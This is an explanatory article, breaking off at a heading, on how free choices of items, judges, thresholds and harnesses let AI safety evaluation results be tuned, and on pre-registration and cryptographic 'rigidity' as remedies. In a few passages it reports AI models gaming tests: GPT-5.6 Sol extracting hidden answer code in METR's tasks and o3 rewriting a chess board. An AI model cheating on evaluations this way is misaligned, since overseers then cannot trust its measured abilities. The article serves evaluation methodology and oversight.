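# Fixing and justifying evaluation parameters in advance to prevent the tuning of AI safety results

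## What can be tuned in a safety evaluation

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves harmfully, or could if asked to. Developers, government institutes and independent organisations run these tests, mostly on large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots and software agents). The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, restrict it or add protections. An evaluation usually ends in a verdict, such as a pass or a fail. The verdict depends on both the model and the choices people make when they set up the test: which questions to ask, how often to ask them, how to score the answers and how many bad answers to tolerate. Each of these choices is an evaluation parameter. Tuning means choosing evaluation parameters, knowingly or not, for the verdict they produce.

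One safeguard against tuning is to require evaluators to make their choices before seeing any results and to publish their reasons. Cryptographers and empirical researchers developed versions of this rule for their own fields before AI evaluators faced a similar problem.

### From items to a verdict

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides a model evaluation into a task, a dataset and a metric. In practice, a safety evaluation has a few more parts. It starts with a pool of items, each a question, prompt or task. HarmBench, a widely used pool, holds 400 descriptions of harmful behaviour in seven categories, including cybercrime, harassment and copyright. The evaluator picks items and sends them to the model through a harness, the software that supplies the prompts, tools, memory and budget during the test. A scoring rule turns each of the model's outputs into a score, and the evaluator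 compares the total with a pass threshold to reach a verdict.

Few evaluators can read every answer in a large test. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes automated evaluations as scoring items without direct human judgement, often by using a large language model. Evaluators call this model the judge.

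Several parties share these choices. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied access to the model and a guide to setting up the harness. METR used its own software tasks and scoring rule. The risk level, "Critical" for AI self-improvement, came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tying evaluation results to safeguards. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post. METR understood the review to concern confidential information and reports that no conclusions changed as a result, but says OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

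*Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result should reflect the thing under test, carry over to real use, and come out the same when others repeat the work. General requirements like these leave the evaluator to choose the number of items and the wording of the judge's instructions.

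### An evaluation with 299 harmful requests

An invented example makes the choices concrete. An evaluator draws 299 harmful requests from a larger pool, sends each one to a model once, and uses a judge to mark every answer as compliance or refusal. The model passes if it complies with none of them. (The number 299 has a statistical reason, which belongs with the discussion of pass thresholds.)

| Evaluation parameter | In the example | Another choice someone could defend |
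|---|---|---|
| Pass threshold | No compliance | Compliance with fewer than 1% of requests |
| Items | 299 requests from a larger pool | 299 requests after removal of ambiguous ones |
| Judge | One language model with one set of instructions | The same model with reworded instructions |
| Failed runs | Run again under the same settings | Left out of the count |
| Harness | Plain chat with the developer's default instructions | Chat without those instructions, or an agent with tools |
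| Attempts | One per request | Ten per request, where any compliance counts |

A model that complies once in 299 trials fails. With a threshold of "fewer than 1%", a model that complied once or twice would pass, while one that complied three times (1.003%) would fail.

The sample of items matters because models refuse some kinds of request far more reliably than others. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected answers from six models to all 400 HarmBench items. Averaged over models and judge instructions, 17.5% of the answers to copyright requests counted as harmful, compared with 3.4% for requests about illegal acts and none for the 25 harassment requests. A 299-item set with few copyright requests is therefore a much easier test.

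*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that common sets of harmful prompts hold only 100 to 500 items, and that researchers cut them down further, sometimes to 40. In many cases they document the selection poorly or not at all, so readers cannot tell how they chose the items. The usual reasons for cutting are innocent, such as a tight budget or a wish for harder items. Some items also deserve removal, such as the drug questions in AdvBench, a popular set, about things that are illegal only in some jurisdictions. But dropping such a question after the model has answered it can change the result, even if the reason is sound.

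In the main experiment, Zhang wrote twelve sets of instructions for a single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4-6, and had it mark the same stored answers under each set. All twelve used the same definition of harm. They differed in whether the judge had to assess an answer claim by claim, in whether they gave it an expert persona, and in surface wording. The share of answers marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3 and from 0.0% to 4.2% for MiniMax M2. Only one set gave MiniMax M2 0.0%, so under a rule that allows no harmful answers, the model passes with that set and fails with the other eleven.

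Most of the spread came from changes in surface wording, such as replacing "senior AI safety evaluator" with "seasoned content safety specialist". Zhang had no human labels for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show which instructions are right, and almost any of them would be easy to defend.

An evaluation also needs a rule for scoring partial answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) classified the responses of Llama 3.1 8B to 876 harmful prompts and found 83.1% refusals, 10.9% partial answers and 5.9% full compliance. Counting the partial answers as compliance would nearly triple the failure rate.

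The treatment of failed runs can also be tuned. Zhang's judge returned unreadable output in 4.6% of cases, and Zhang excluded these after checking that other treatments did not change the main conclusions. If the same share of 299 answers were unreadable, that would be about fourteen answers, and with a threshold of zero, any one of them could decide the verdict.

METR faced a harder version of this problem when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human needs) that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness, in one task by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting the cheating runs as failures, METR's standard rule, gave about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered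 none of these a robust measurement. This test measured capability rather than refusals, but here too the result depended on how the doubtful runs were treated, varying more than twentyfold for the same set of runs.

Changes to the harness can alter safety results even when they look like technical details. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found that changing otherwise identical items from open-ended to multiple-choice questions moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Beyer and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters to overcome a model's refusal. The attack succeeded on 77% of prompts with Meta's recommended chat format and on 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a user's request.

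Finally, a model can refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. Larsen gave each of the 876 prompts to four small models twenty times, varying the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer agreed with the label from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time. At that rate, about 22 of 299 requests would get a different label. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems probably have, so the exact figures may not carry over. If any compliance counts as a failure, more attempts make the test stricter, but they also give the judge more chances to mark a harmless answer as harmful, as Beyer and colleagues point out.

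### Fixing a choice and justifying it

The safeguard requires evaluators to fix and justify the value in every row of the table. Fixing a value means choosing it before seeing results, and justifying it means explaining why it was chosen over others. An evaluator can easily do one without the other.

Suppose an evaluator announces, a month before the test, that the model will pass with up to seven compliances, and gives no reason. The test results cannot have influenced this threshold. But the evaluator may have tried an earlier version of the model, seen five compliances, and chosen a threshold that the new version would probably meet. Announcing the threshold early does not prevent this. Even if the evaluator had no such knowledge, a pass would be little evidence that the model is safe enough, because no reason was given for allowing seven compliances.

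Suppose the evaluator announces nothing in advance and the model complies once. The evaluator rereads the request, decides it was ambiguous, and writes a careful case for removing it. The case may be correct, but nobody would have written it if the model had refused, and nobody checked the other 298 requests for faults, such as being so crude that every model refuses them. Most evaluation parameters have several values that a reasonable person could defend, so good reasons for a choice are easy to find after seeing the results.

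In *Justify your alpha*, Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) responded to proposals for a stricter common cut-off for statistical significance, 0.005. They asked researchers to report and justify all their design choices, including the cut-off (alpha). A cut-off justified for a particular study can suit it better than a common one, but it gives the researcher room for tuning that a common cut-off removes. That freedom is tolerable mainly because the researcher justifies the cut-off when designing the study.

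To meet both demands for the 299 requests, evaluators would have to publish a dated document, called a pre-registration, that gives a value for each row of the table and a reason for each value that makes sense to someone who doesn't know how the model performed.

### Deliberate and unnoticed tuning

An evaluator who wants a pass can try twelve sets of judge instructions and report the one that finds zero failures. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) models a researcher who does something similar. P-hacking is the practice of trying analyses until one yields a significant result. The modeled researcher keeps the data fixed and varies the set-up of the language model that labels them until the labels support the desired claim. Both of the paper's tasks were constructed so that the claimed effect does not exist, so any support for it comes from the researcher's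 choices.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the image of a researcher fishing for a result misleads people about a more common problem, which is that the researcher's choices depend on the data. Let *y* be the data, φ the researcher's choices and T(*y*; φ) the result. Someone who fishes computes T(*y*; φ₁), T(*y*; φ₂) and so on, and reports the best. But a single result can still be misleading if it is T(*y*; φ(*y*)), because with different data the same honest researcher would have made different, equally reasonable choices. In the example, *y* is the model's 299 answers and φ is one value from each row of the table. An evaluator who truthfully says "I scored it only once" has ruled out fishing, but hasn't shown that φ would have been the same if the model had answered differently.

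Evaluators can tune a result by checking for errors unevenly. Edge's *Blind Analysis* describes how people tend to trust a measurement that matches their prediction and search for errors in one that does not. Suppose an evaluator expects a pass, but the judge reports three compliances and 296 refusals. The evaluator reads only the three transcripts marked as compliances and finds a bug in the harness, an ambiguous request and a mistake by the judge. All three corrections are right, and they bring the count to zero, but the unread refusals may include a compliance that the judge missed. The physicist Saul Perlmutter and his co-author Robert MacCoun, quoted in Inside Higher Ed, list motives for distorted inference that include the wish to avoid publishing odd results, and say that such biases "can be conscious or unconscious".

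Good working practice can lead to the same drift. The International Network's guidance tells evaluators to start with small runs, confirm that results are "broadly in the expected range", and investigate large discrepancies with scores that the developer has reported. These checks catch real faults, such as a badly configured copy of the model, but they also bias results towards the developer's figures, because evaluators recheck surprising scores and often leave expected ones unchecked. To reduce this bias, the guidance tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of items and report results on another that they have not looked at. The guidance covers capability tests and excludes refusal tests like the 299 requests, though the same drift can occur there.

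The two kinds of tuning are hard to tell apart from outside. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) relays a complaint that researchers who use language models fail to report how many prompts they tried without success. Without that history, a reader sees only the version that worked. Knowing whether the evaluator is honest also helps little, because even an honest evaluator can produce a false pass, in which a model passes although its true rate of harmful behaviour is above the tolerated rate.

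### Tuning towards an alarming finding

A developer with a launch date has an interest in its model passing a safety evaluation, while other people have an interest in it failing. Beyer and colleagues observe that most papers on attacks against language models report results at one setting, typically the one that gives the highest attack success rate the researchers' resources allow. A reader who mistakes this for the model's ordinary failure rate will think the model less safe than it is.

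In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compare research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those attempts largely collapsed after Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had unknowingly cued the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues see similar risks in scheming research, because many of the researchers are sincerely worried about AI, which makes over-interpretation tempting, and because some test scenarios leave the model few ways to reach its goal except the unethical one.

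One example from Summerfield and colleagues is the scoring rule in a study of models that cheat at chess. The study counted a game as hacked if the model tampered with the board or merely made an unexpected move, which could just as well be a bad move. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%, and the claim about it depends much more on the wider definition. They do not argue that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. Their paper is a critical reading of selected studies, so it does not estimate how often this kind of tuning occurs.

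An evaluator who wanted an alarming result could use the 299 requests just as well. If the evaluator filled the set with copyright requests, counted partial answers as compliance, allowed ten attempts at each request and kept the strictest of twelve judge instructions, a model that passed the original test could fail badly. The evaluator could also write a plausible defence of each of these settings.

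## How much a free choice can move a result

Simple probability gives a rough idea of how much such choices matter. Measured cases from AI evaluation show how much results can differ in practice between defensible settings.

### Picking the analysis that passes

Suppose one analysis gives a false pass with probability ε. It avoids a false pass with probability 1 − ε, and N independent analyses all avoid one with probability (1 − ε)^N. If the author may run all N and report any that passes, the chance of a false pass is

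1 − (1 − ε)^N

When Nε is small, the chance of a false pass is close to Nε, so having ten analyses to choose from makes a false pass almost ten times as likely. With ε at 5%, having fourteen makes a false pass more likely than not.

*Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) applies this formula to elliptic curves, the mathematical objects behind many encryption standards. Suppose someone writing a standard secretly knows of a weakness that affects a fraction ε of curves. If they can choose among N curves that all look acceptable, the formula gives the chance that at least one is weak, "assuming statistical independence".

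Evaluations often break that condition, because many alternative analyses reuse the same answers from the model. If one threshold allows no failures and another allows one, every result that passes the strict threshold also passes the loose one, so an evaluator who can use either gets a false pass exactly as often as with the loose one alone. Two judges that mark the same 299 answers will agree on most of them, so a second judge usually adds less risk than a second set of answers would. When analyses overlap like this, the true risk usually lies between the risk of the most lenient single analysis and the figure from the formula, and it can never exceed the sum of the separate risks.

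### The 299 requests with a free choice

In the invented example, a model passes if it complies with none of 299 harmful requests. Suppose a true compliance rate of 1% is too high to tolerate, and the judge makes no mistakes. A model with that rate refuses all 299 requests with probability 0.99^299, so the planned test has a false-pass rate of about 5%.

Suppose the evaluator is willing to excuse a single compliance after seeing it. The chance of exactly one compliance is 299 × 0.01 × 0.99^298, or about 15%, which raises the false-pass rate to 20%. An evaluator who would excuse one compliance, and would have kept the original rule if there had been none, is in effect running a test that allows one compliance, even if they change the rule only once and for a reason that seems sound.

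Alternatively, the evaluator keeps the threshold at zero but, after a failure, finds fault with the sample and draws 299 new requests. With up to five samples, the chance of a false pass is 1 − (1 − 0.0495)^5, or about 22%. Both raising the threshold and redrawing the sample increases it to about 67%.

| Compliances allowed | One sample | Best of five samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 22% |
| One | 20% | 67% |
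| Two | 42% | 94% |

The last row matches the threshold of "fewer than 1%", which someone could easily defend before the test.

The chance of passing rises by an even larger factor for more harmful models. A model with a true rate of 2% passes the planned test about once in 420 attempts. If evaluators can excuse one compliance and choose among five samples, it passes about once in 12.

An evaluator who wants an alarming result can use the same arithmetic. A model that complies with one request in a thousand fails the planned test 26% of the time. If the evaluator draws five samples and reports the worst, the model fails 78% of the time.

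### Counting bits of freedom

Suppose an evaluator can defend three thresholds, four judges, five samples and two rules for excluding unreadable answers. The evaluator then has 3 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 120 possible analyses to choose from. A choice among N equally available options amounts to log₂ N bits, so this one amounts to about 6.9 bits. The count leaves out the harness and the question format, which changed the safety scores in Gringras's study.

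If all 120 analyses were independent and each had a 5% false-pass rate, at least one would give a false pass 99.8% of the time. The analyses overlap, but the risk is still high, because choosing only the threshold (zero, one or two) and the sample already gives the 94% in the table.

An evaluator could keep all 120 options open and make the test stricter to compensate. To hold the overall risk at 5% however much the analyses overlap, each one would need a false-pass rate of at most 5%/120, or 0.042%. Even if the model must refuse every request to pass, that takes 775 requests instead of 299. Each doubling of the number of options adds about 69 requests, and fixing the choices in advance avoids this increase.

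The number of bits depends on how many options there are, not on how different they are. A choice between two judges that almost always agree adds one bit but very little risk. Replacing an accurate judge with one that misses half the harmful answers, however, raises the false-pass rate of the planned test from 5% to 22%. Zhang's results for DeepSeek V3 show that differences of this size are realistic.

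### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR produced three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours, by treating the same cheating runs in three ways. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest estimate was 5 to 40 hours. The other two estimates fall outside it because it covers only chance variation under one counting rule. Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and the interval for the resulting estimate was 13 to 11,400 hours.

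The 11.3-hour figure follows from METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also describes this as METR's normal practice. Both METR and Transformer described the rule after the runs, so a dated statement from before the evaluation would be stronger evidence that the rule came first.

The rule also leaves open which runs count as cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff and automated checks flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then settle the scores before METR calculates the time horizon. This order limits the room for tuning, but a reviewer who can see that a flagged run succeeded still knows which decision would lower the estimate. To limit tuning of the harness as well, METR chooses and adjusts it on a small set of tasks, then runs the model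 on a separate, larger set.

More routine choices have smaller effects. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) refitted the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a range of reasonable curves. The standard estimate of the model's time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5, and the estimate for 80% reliability, the task length at which the model succeeds four times in five, by a factor of two. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the standard estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

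In another check, METR replaced every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper and it crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length. METR found that reasonable choices generally kept estimates within its wide confidence intervals, but that most of the alternatives would lower the 50% estimates for recent models. An evaluator who wanted a lower figure could therefore have reached one through any of several defensible choices.

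The same post describes a mistake in the original model that METR had corrected earlier that month. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR was right to fix the error even though the results were already known, and it explained the change, so readers could judge the reason.

### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a capability test made up of puzzle games. The model has to work out the rules and goal of each game by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for the new model, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

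The lower score came from the Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% score used maximum effort and the 99.9% score used the "high" setting. At maximum effort, the model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. ARC Prize ran six effort levels on each harness and published all twelve results. They range from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the Provider Adapter.

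*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) had set a rule for official scores in April. Every model would get the same short system prompt, with no tools and no harness, ARC Prize's term for software that helps the model beyond this minimal set-up. ARC Prize wanted to measure how models cope with unfamiliar problems, and it gave evidence that specially built harnesses obscure this. Researchers had built harnesses around three public games, and ARC Prize tested them on the full public set. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0.0% on another. The Standard harness largely follows the April rule, so ARC Prize had made and justified the choice behind the 62.7% more than four months earlier.

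On 29 July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI changed two settings. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI argued that evaluators should use the settings in its own products because they better reflect how people use the models.

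ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet partly agreed. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that are available to every user, as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost. He made this distinction publicly before Astra's results came out, which gives the 99.9% score some prior justification. But ARC Prize's commitment to publish scores from both harnesses appeared in the same post as the results, so the evidence for a rule fixed in advance is weaker for the 99.9% than for the 62.7%.

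A written rule also doesn't guarantee that evaluators will follow it. ARC Prize's testing policy, in a version that links to the Astra results, caps spending at $10,000 per run. Each of the twelve Astra results cost more than $17,000.

The dispute has no obvious right answer. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) points out that giving every model the same prompt can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. But letting the prompts vary gives evaluators room to tune while appearing fair. The same dilemma applies to harnesses.

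People can easily mix scores from different harnesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including The Next Web's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement.

According to The Next Web, Fortune also found that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publication. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score also differed between the draft OpenAI sent to journalists (98.6%) and the live post (99.99%). The 98.6% matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the result from another effort level. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn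 Chen of Snorkel AI offers a more innocent explanation, that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version, harness and grading are still changing. Some of the changes also raised the scores of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

The difference between the results of two rules shows how much room there is for tuning, but it doesn't show that anyone tuned. METR published all three of its estimates, and ARC Prize published the scores from both harnesses side by side. Showing that someone tuned would require evidence that their choice depended on the results, such as a record of the versions they tried and dropped.

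### Testing many models and publishing one

There is evidence of selective publication on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score on a leaderboard. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) reports that Singh and colleagues found that some providers privately tested many variants of a model before release and published only the best-performing one.

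In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues simulated testing several variants of a model and reporting only the best score. When the variants averaged 1200, the best of 20 scored about 50 points higher. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 lies about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, so a standard deviation of only about 27 points would produce that gain. In another simulation, a provider whose models were weaker on average overtook a competitor by testing several variants when the competitor submitted only one.

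A developer has good reason to release its best variant, but publishing the same score that was used to choose it distorts the leaderboard. Part of a winning score is usually luck, so a fresh test of the chosen variant would tend to give a lower score.

The same can happen with safety tests. Suppose a developer trains 20 variants of a model, each with a true compliance rate of 1%, and runs the planned 299-request test on each. If their failures are independent, at least one variant passes 64% of the time, although none is safer than the others. Even if the evaluator fixed every parameter in advance, the developer's choice of which variant to submit can produce a false pass.

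Leech and colleagues list 44 questionable practices in machine learning, several of which match the choices in the 299-request example. "Subset hacking" means cutting down a benchmark until the favoured model wins, and "harness hacking" means picking the most favourable harness after seeing the results. They report that Llama-65b scored about 30% lower on a widely used knowledge test with one harness than with two others, because of subtle differences in prompt formatting. A "golden seed" is the luckiest of many random starting points for training. In one case, the best of 10,000 seeds gave a spurious gain of 1.82% on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark.

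In their catalogue, Leech and colleagues also mark choosing the best prompt after the fact as a practice that could plausibly happen by accident, but they do not mark subset or harness hacking this way. Gelman and Loken's argument makes this distinction less clear, because an evaluator who removes ambiguous items after seeing the answers may cut down a benchmark without meaning to favour a model. Leech and colleagues aim to show that such practices occur, and they do not estimate how common any of them is.

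## Rigidity in cryptographic parameter selection

Many encryption standards contain public constants, and the person who picks them may have a hidden reason for preferring one value. Since the late 1990s, cryptographers have argued about how to stop that person from exploiting the freedom to choose among many defensible values. The main remedy is rigidity, which means that the selection process leaves its author few possible outcomes to choose from.

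### Why many users share one curve

Much of internet encryption relies on elliptic curves. In cryptography, an elliptic curve is the set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ − 3x + b, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime p. A fixed rule for adding two points on the curve gives a third.

Suppose Alice and Bob want to agree on a secret key over an open line. They first choose a curve and a starting point P. Alice picks a secret number m, adds together m copies of P, and sends Bob the result, mP. Bob picks a secret number n and sends nP. Alice multiplies Bob's point by m, Bob multiplies Alice's point by n, and both get the same point, mnP, from which they derive the key. An eavesdropper sees only P, mP and nP. Working out m or n from these can be easy on a badly chosen curve, but on a well-chosen curve with a 256-bit prime, the best published method takes roughly 2^128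 steps, which is far beyond any computer.

The curve is not a secret, so millions of people can use the same one. *Public-Key Encryption Resistant to Parameter Subversion and its Realization from Efficiently-Embeddable Groups* (Auerbach, Bellare and Kiltz) lists the advantages of sharing a curve. Programmers avoid the error-prone work of generating their own curves, and software creates keys faster. If all users had their own curves, public keys would be longer, and an encrypted message could reveal its intended reader. Good curves are also rare. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) examined a million curves and found that only about one in 30,000 met the strictest version of two common security criteria.

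Users can test a shared curve against every published attack, but they have to trust that whoever chose it didn't know of an unpublished one. Auerbach and colleagues give Dual EC, a standard random number generator, as the main example of misplaced trust. It used two fixed points, and anyone who knew the hidden numerical relation between them could break it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicate that NIST, the US standards agency, adopted points supplied by the National Security Agency (NSA). Many cryptographers now believe that the NSA chose the points so that it could break the generator.

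### A weakness that only the chooser knows

SafeCurves is Bernstein and Lange's website for rating curves. Its page *Rigidity* describes a threat in which someone discovers an attack that public research has missed and that works on a small fraction of curves, then steers a standard towards a vulnerable curve.

Bernstein and colleagues modelled this threat in a paper revised in 2015. They wrote it as a mock manual for "Jerry", an authority who picks the curve and secretly works with an eavesdropper. Jerry publishes a curve E, a starting point P and supporting data S, such as the number from which he derived the curve. The public accepts them if A(E, P, S) = 1, where A represents all the public's checks. A fraction ε of the curves that pass the public security tests is secretly weak. Jerry succeeds if he can find a weak curve with supporting data that the public will accept.

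Jerry's chances therefore grow with the number of curves the public would accept, just as an evaluator's chance of a false pass grows with the number of available analyses. To find plausible values for ε, Bernstein and colleagues took published attacks and estimated how often each would work on a curve not designed to resist it. The results ranged from about one curve in 16 to one in 33 million. A secret weakness affecting one curve in a million would fall within that range, but outsiders cannot know whether such a weakness exists.

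### Four levels of rigidity

SafeCurves sorts selection processes into four levels, the highest of which is fully rigid, meaning that the author has explained the whole process. The best-known example is Bernstein's Curve25519. To make arithmetic fast, Bernstein wanted a prime close to a power of two and slightly below a multiple of 32 bits, and he settled on about 256 bits for "a comfortable security level". Among six candidates he chose 2^255 − 19, because 19 was smaller than the corresponding number in each of the others. Also for speed, he chose the equation y² = x³ + Ax² + x and wanted (A − 2)/4 to be a small whole number.

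The remaining conditions concerned security. Every curve has a related curve called its twist, and attackers can exploit a weak twist if software fails to check the points it receives. Bernstein required the number of points to be four times a prime on one of the two curves and eight times a prime on the other, with both primes above 2^252. The requirement that both primes exceed 2^252 ruled out A = 358990 and A = 464586. The smallest remaining value was A = 486662, and anyone who repeats the search will get the same number.

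SafeCurves calls a process somewhat rigid if its author has left some details unexplained but those details give little control over the result. In 2005, the German consortium Brainpool published curves that it had derived from the digits of pi and e with the hash function SHA-1. Bernstein and Lange list several choices that Brainpool did not explain. It could have used another hash function, such as RIPEMD-160 or SHA-256, or other constants, such as √2 and √3. It also kept the hash input at 160 bits for every size of curve and took the input for each size from further digits of pi and e.

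A manipulatable process has a large unexplained input. The NSA produced the curve NIST P-256 from a 160-bit number, called the seed, that begins c49d3608. The standard gives the seed but not the reason for choosing it.

In a trivially manipulatable process, the chooser can start with the curve they want and work backwards to the input. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, for example, published the curve FRP256v1 in 2011 with no explanation. To show how little protection an unexplained choice gives, Bernstein and colleagues took the same prime and looked for a curve whose coefficient b consisted almost entirely of a repeated joke containing "BADA55", which stood in for a secret weakness. In 78 minutes on a single processor core, they found one that passed all the public security tests.

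In the mailing-list post *BADA55 elliptic curves*, Perrin (2014) restated the levels of rigidity as the number of possibilities a dishonest chooser can search. A trivially manipulatable process requires no search, and in a manipulatable one only computing power limits the search, perhaps to 2^80 attempts. He estimated at least 2^20 possibilities for a somewhat rigid process like Brainpool's. A fully rigid process still leaves a few bits of arbitrary choice, such as the form of the equation. Perrin was replying to a reader who had pointed out that people can justify many choices as efficient. He agreed that the line between somewhat rigid and fully rigid is less sharp than the others, but thought the distinction still made sense because a fully rigid process minimises arbitrary choices.

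Bernstein and Lange defined these levels themselves, and Bernstein's own curve received the highest rating. But the reasons for each rating are public, so readers can check them.

### Why hashing a seed does not prove a random choice

A hash function turns any input into an output of fixed length, and a good one makes it impractical to find an input that produces a chosen output. NIST's check for P-256 relies on this property. It hashes the seed to get a number c and confirms that b²c = −27 modulo p. Someone who wants a particular weak curve therefore cannot work backwards from the curve to find a seed for it.

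ANSI X9.62, a cryptography standard for the financial industry, claimed that a check of this kind "serves as proof" that the parameters "were indeed generated at random". SafeCurves calls this proof non-existent, because the check shows only that the coefficients came from the hash function. NIST more accurately claimed only this about its own check.

Michael Scott explained the problem in an online post in 1999, shortly after NIST announced the curves. Suppose one curve in a million has a structure that "they" know how to exploit. They can generate a million random seeds, keep one that produces a weak curve, and present it as the first seed they tried. Scott added that an agency with enough computing power might generate a billion seeds.

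Fifteen years later, Bernstein and colleagues carried out such a search, looking for a seed that had a hash beginning with BADA55EC and led to a curve that passed strict security tests. About one hash in 4.3 billion begins with those eight characters. For the prime used in P-256, a cluster of 41 graphics processors tested about seven billion seeds a second and within seven hours found a suitable one, which looks as random as NIST's.

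Bernstein and colleagues do not claim that the NSA or anyone else sabotaged a curve in this way. An honest agency that picked one random seed would also have published a meaningless string of digits, so no one can tell from the published seed whether the curve was sabotaged.

### Constants with nothing up the sleeve

Scott proposed a simpler method, in which the standard would take b from the digits of pi and increase it by one until the curve met the security test. Everyone would accept that the digits of pi have no special relation to elliptic curves, so nobody would suspect that the chooser had "cooked" the result. Cryptographers call a constant from such a familiar source a nothing-up-my-sleeve number. Brainpool adopted the same idea when it replaced unexplained seeds with pi and e.

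Bernstein and colleagues asked how many procedures of this kind the public would accept. They had no surveys to go on, so they extrapolated from constants that cryptographers had already used without complaint. The hash function MD5 uses the sines of whole numbers, SHA-1 uses square roots, the cipher RC5 uses the golden ratio, and the cipher ARIA uses 1/π. From such examples they drew up what they considered a conservative list of 17 constants:

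- π, e, Euler's constant and the golden ratio
- √2, √3, √5 and √7
- the natural logarithm of 2
- ζ(3) and ζ(5), two values of the Riemann zeta function
- the sine, cosine and tangent of 1 and of 2

They also allowed the reciprocals, which almost doubled the number of options.

Besides varying the constant, Bernstein and colleagues programmed an average of just over three ways to turn each constant into a string of bits. They combined these with ten hash functions, nine ways to add a counter, twelve combinations of input length and byte order, and eight ways to derive the curve's two coefficients. Together, these choices give nearly 900,000 procedures, each of which looks like a natural variation on Brainpool's method. This total is in line with the roughly 2^20 (about a million) that the paper reports.

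"How to Manipulate Curve Standards" describes a search for elliptic curves with the string BADA55 somewhere in one coefficient, a target chosen beforehand that about one curve in 136,000 would meet by chance. There were about a million procedures to try, and several produced such a curve. One used cos(1) as its constant, and the paper first presents it as an improvement on Brainpool, with a reason for each step. SHA3-512 replaces the outdated SHA-1, plain counting replaces a complicated search pattern, and cos(1) is a natural choice because earlier designers had used sin(1) and e.

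The paper also gives a second curve containing the same string, this time derived from e. A footnote explains that two examples give readers some assurance that the authors chose the string in advance. With only one curve, they could have generated a few results, spotted an amusing string, and pretended they had been looking for it all along.

### Counting the rules someone could defend

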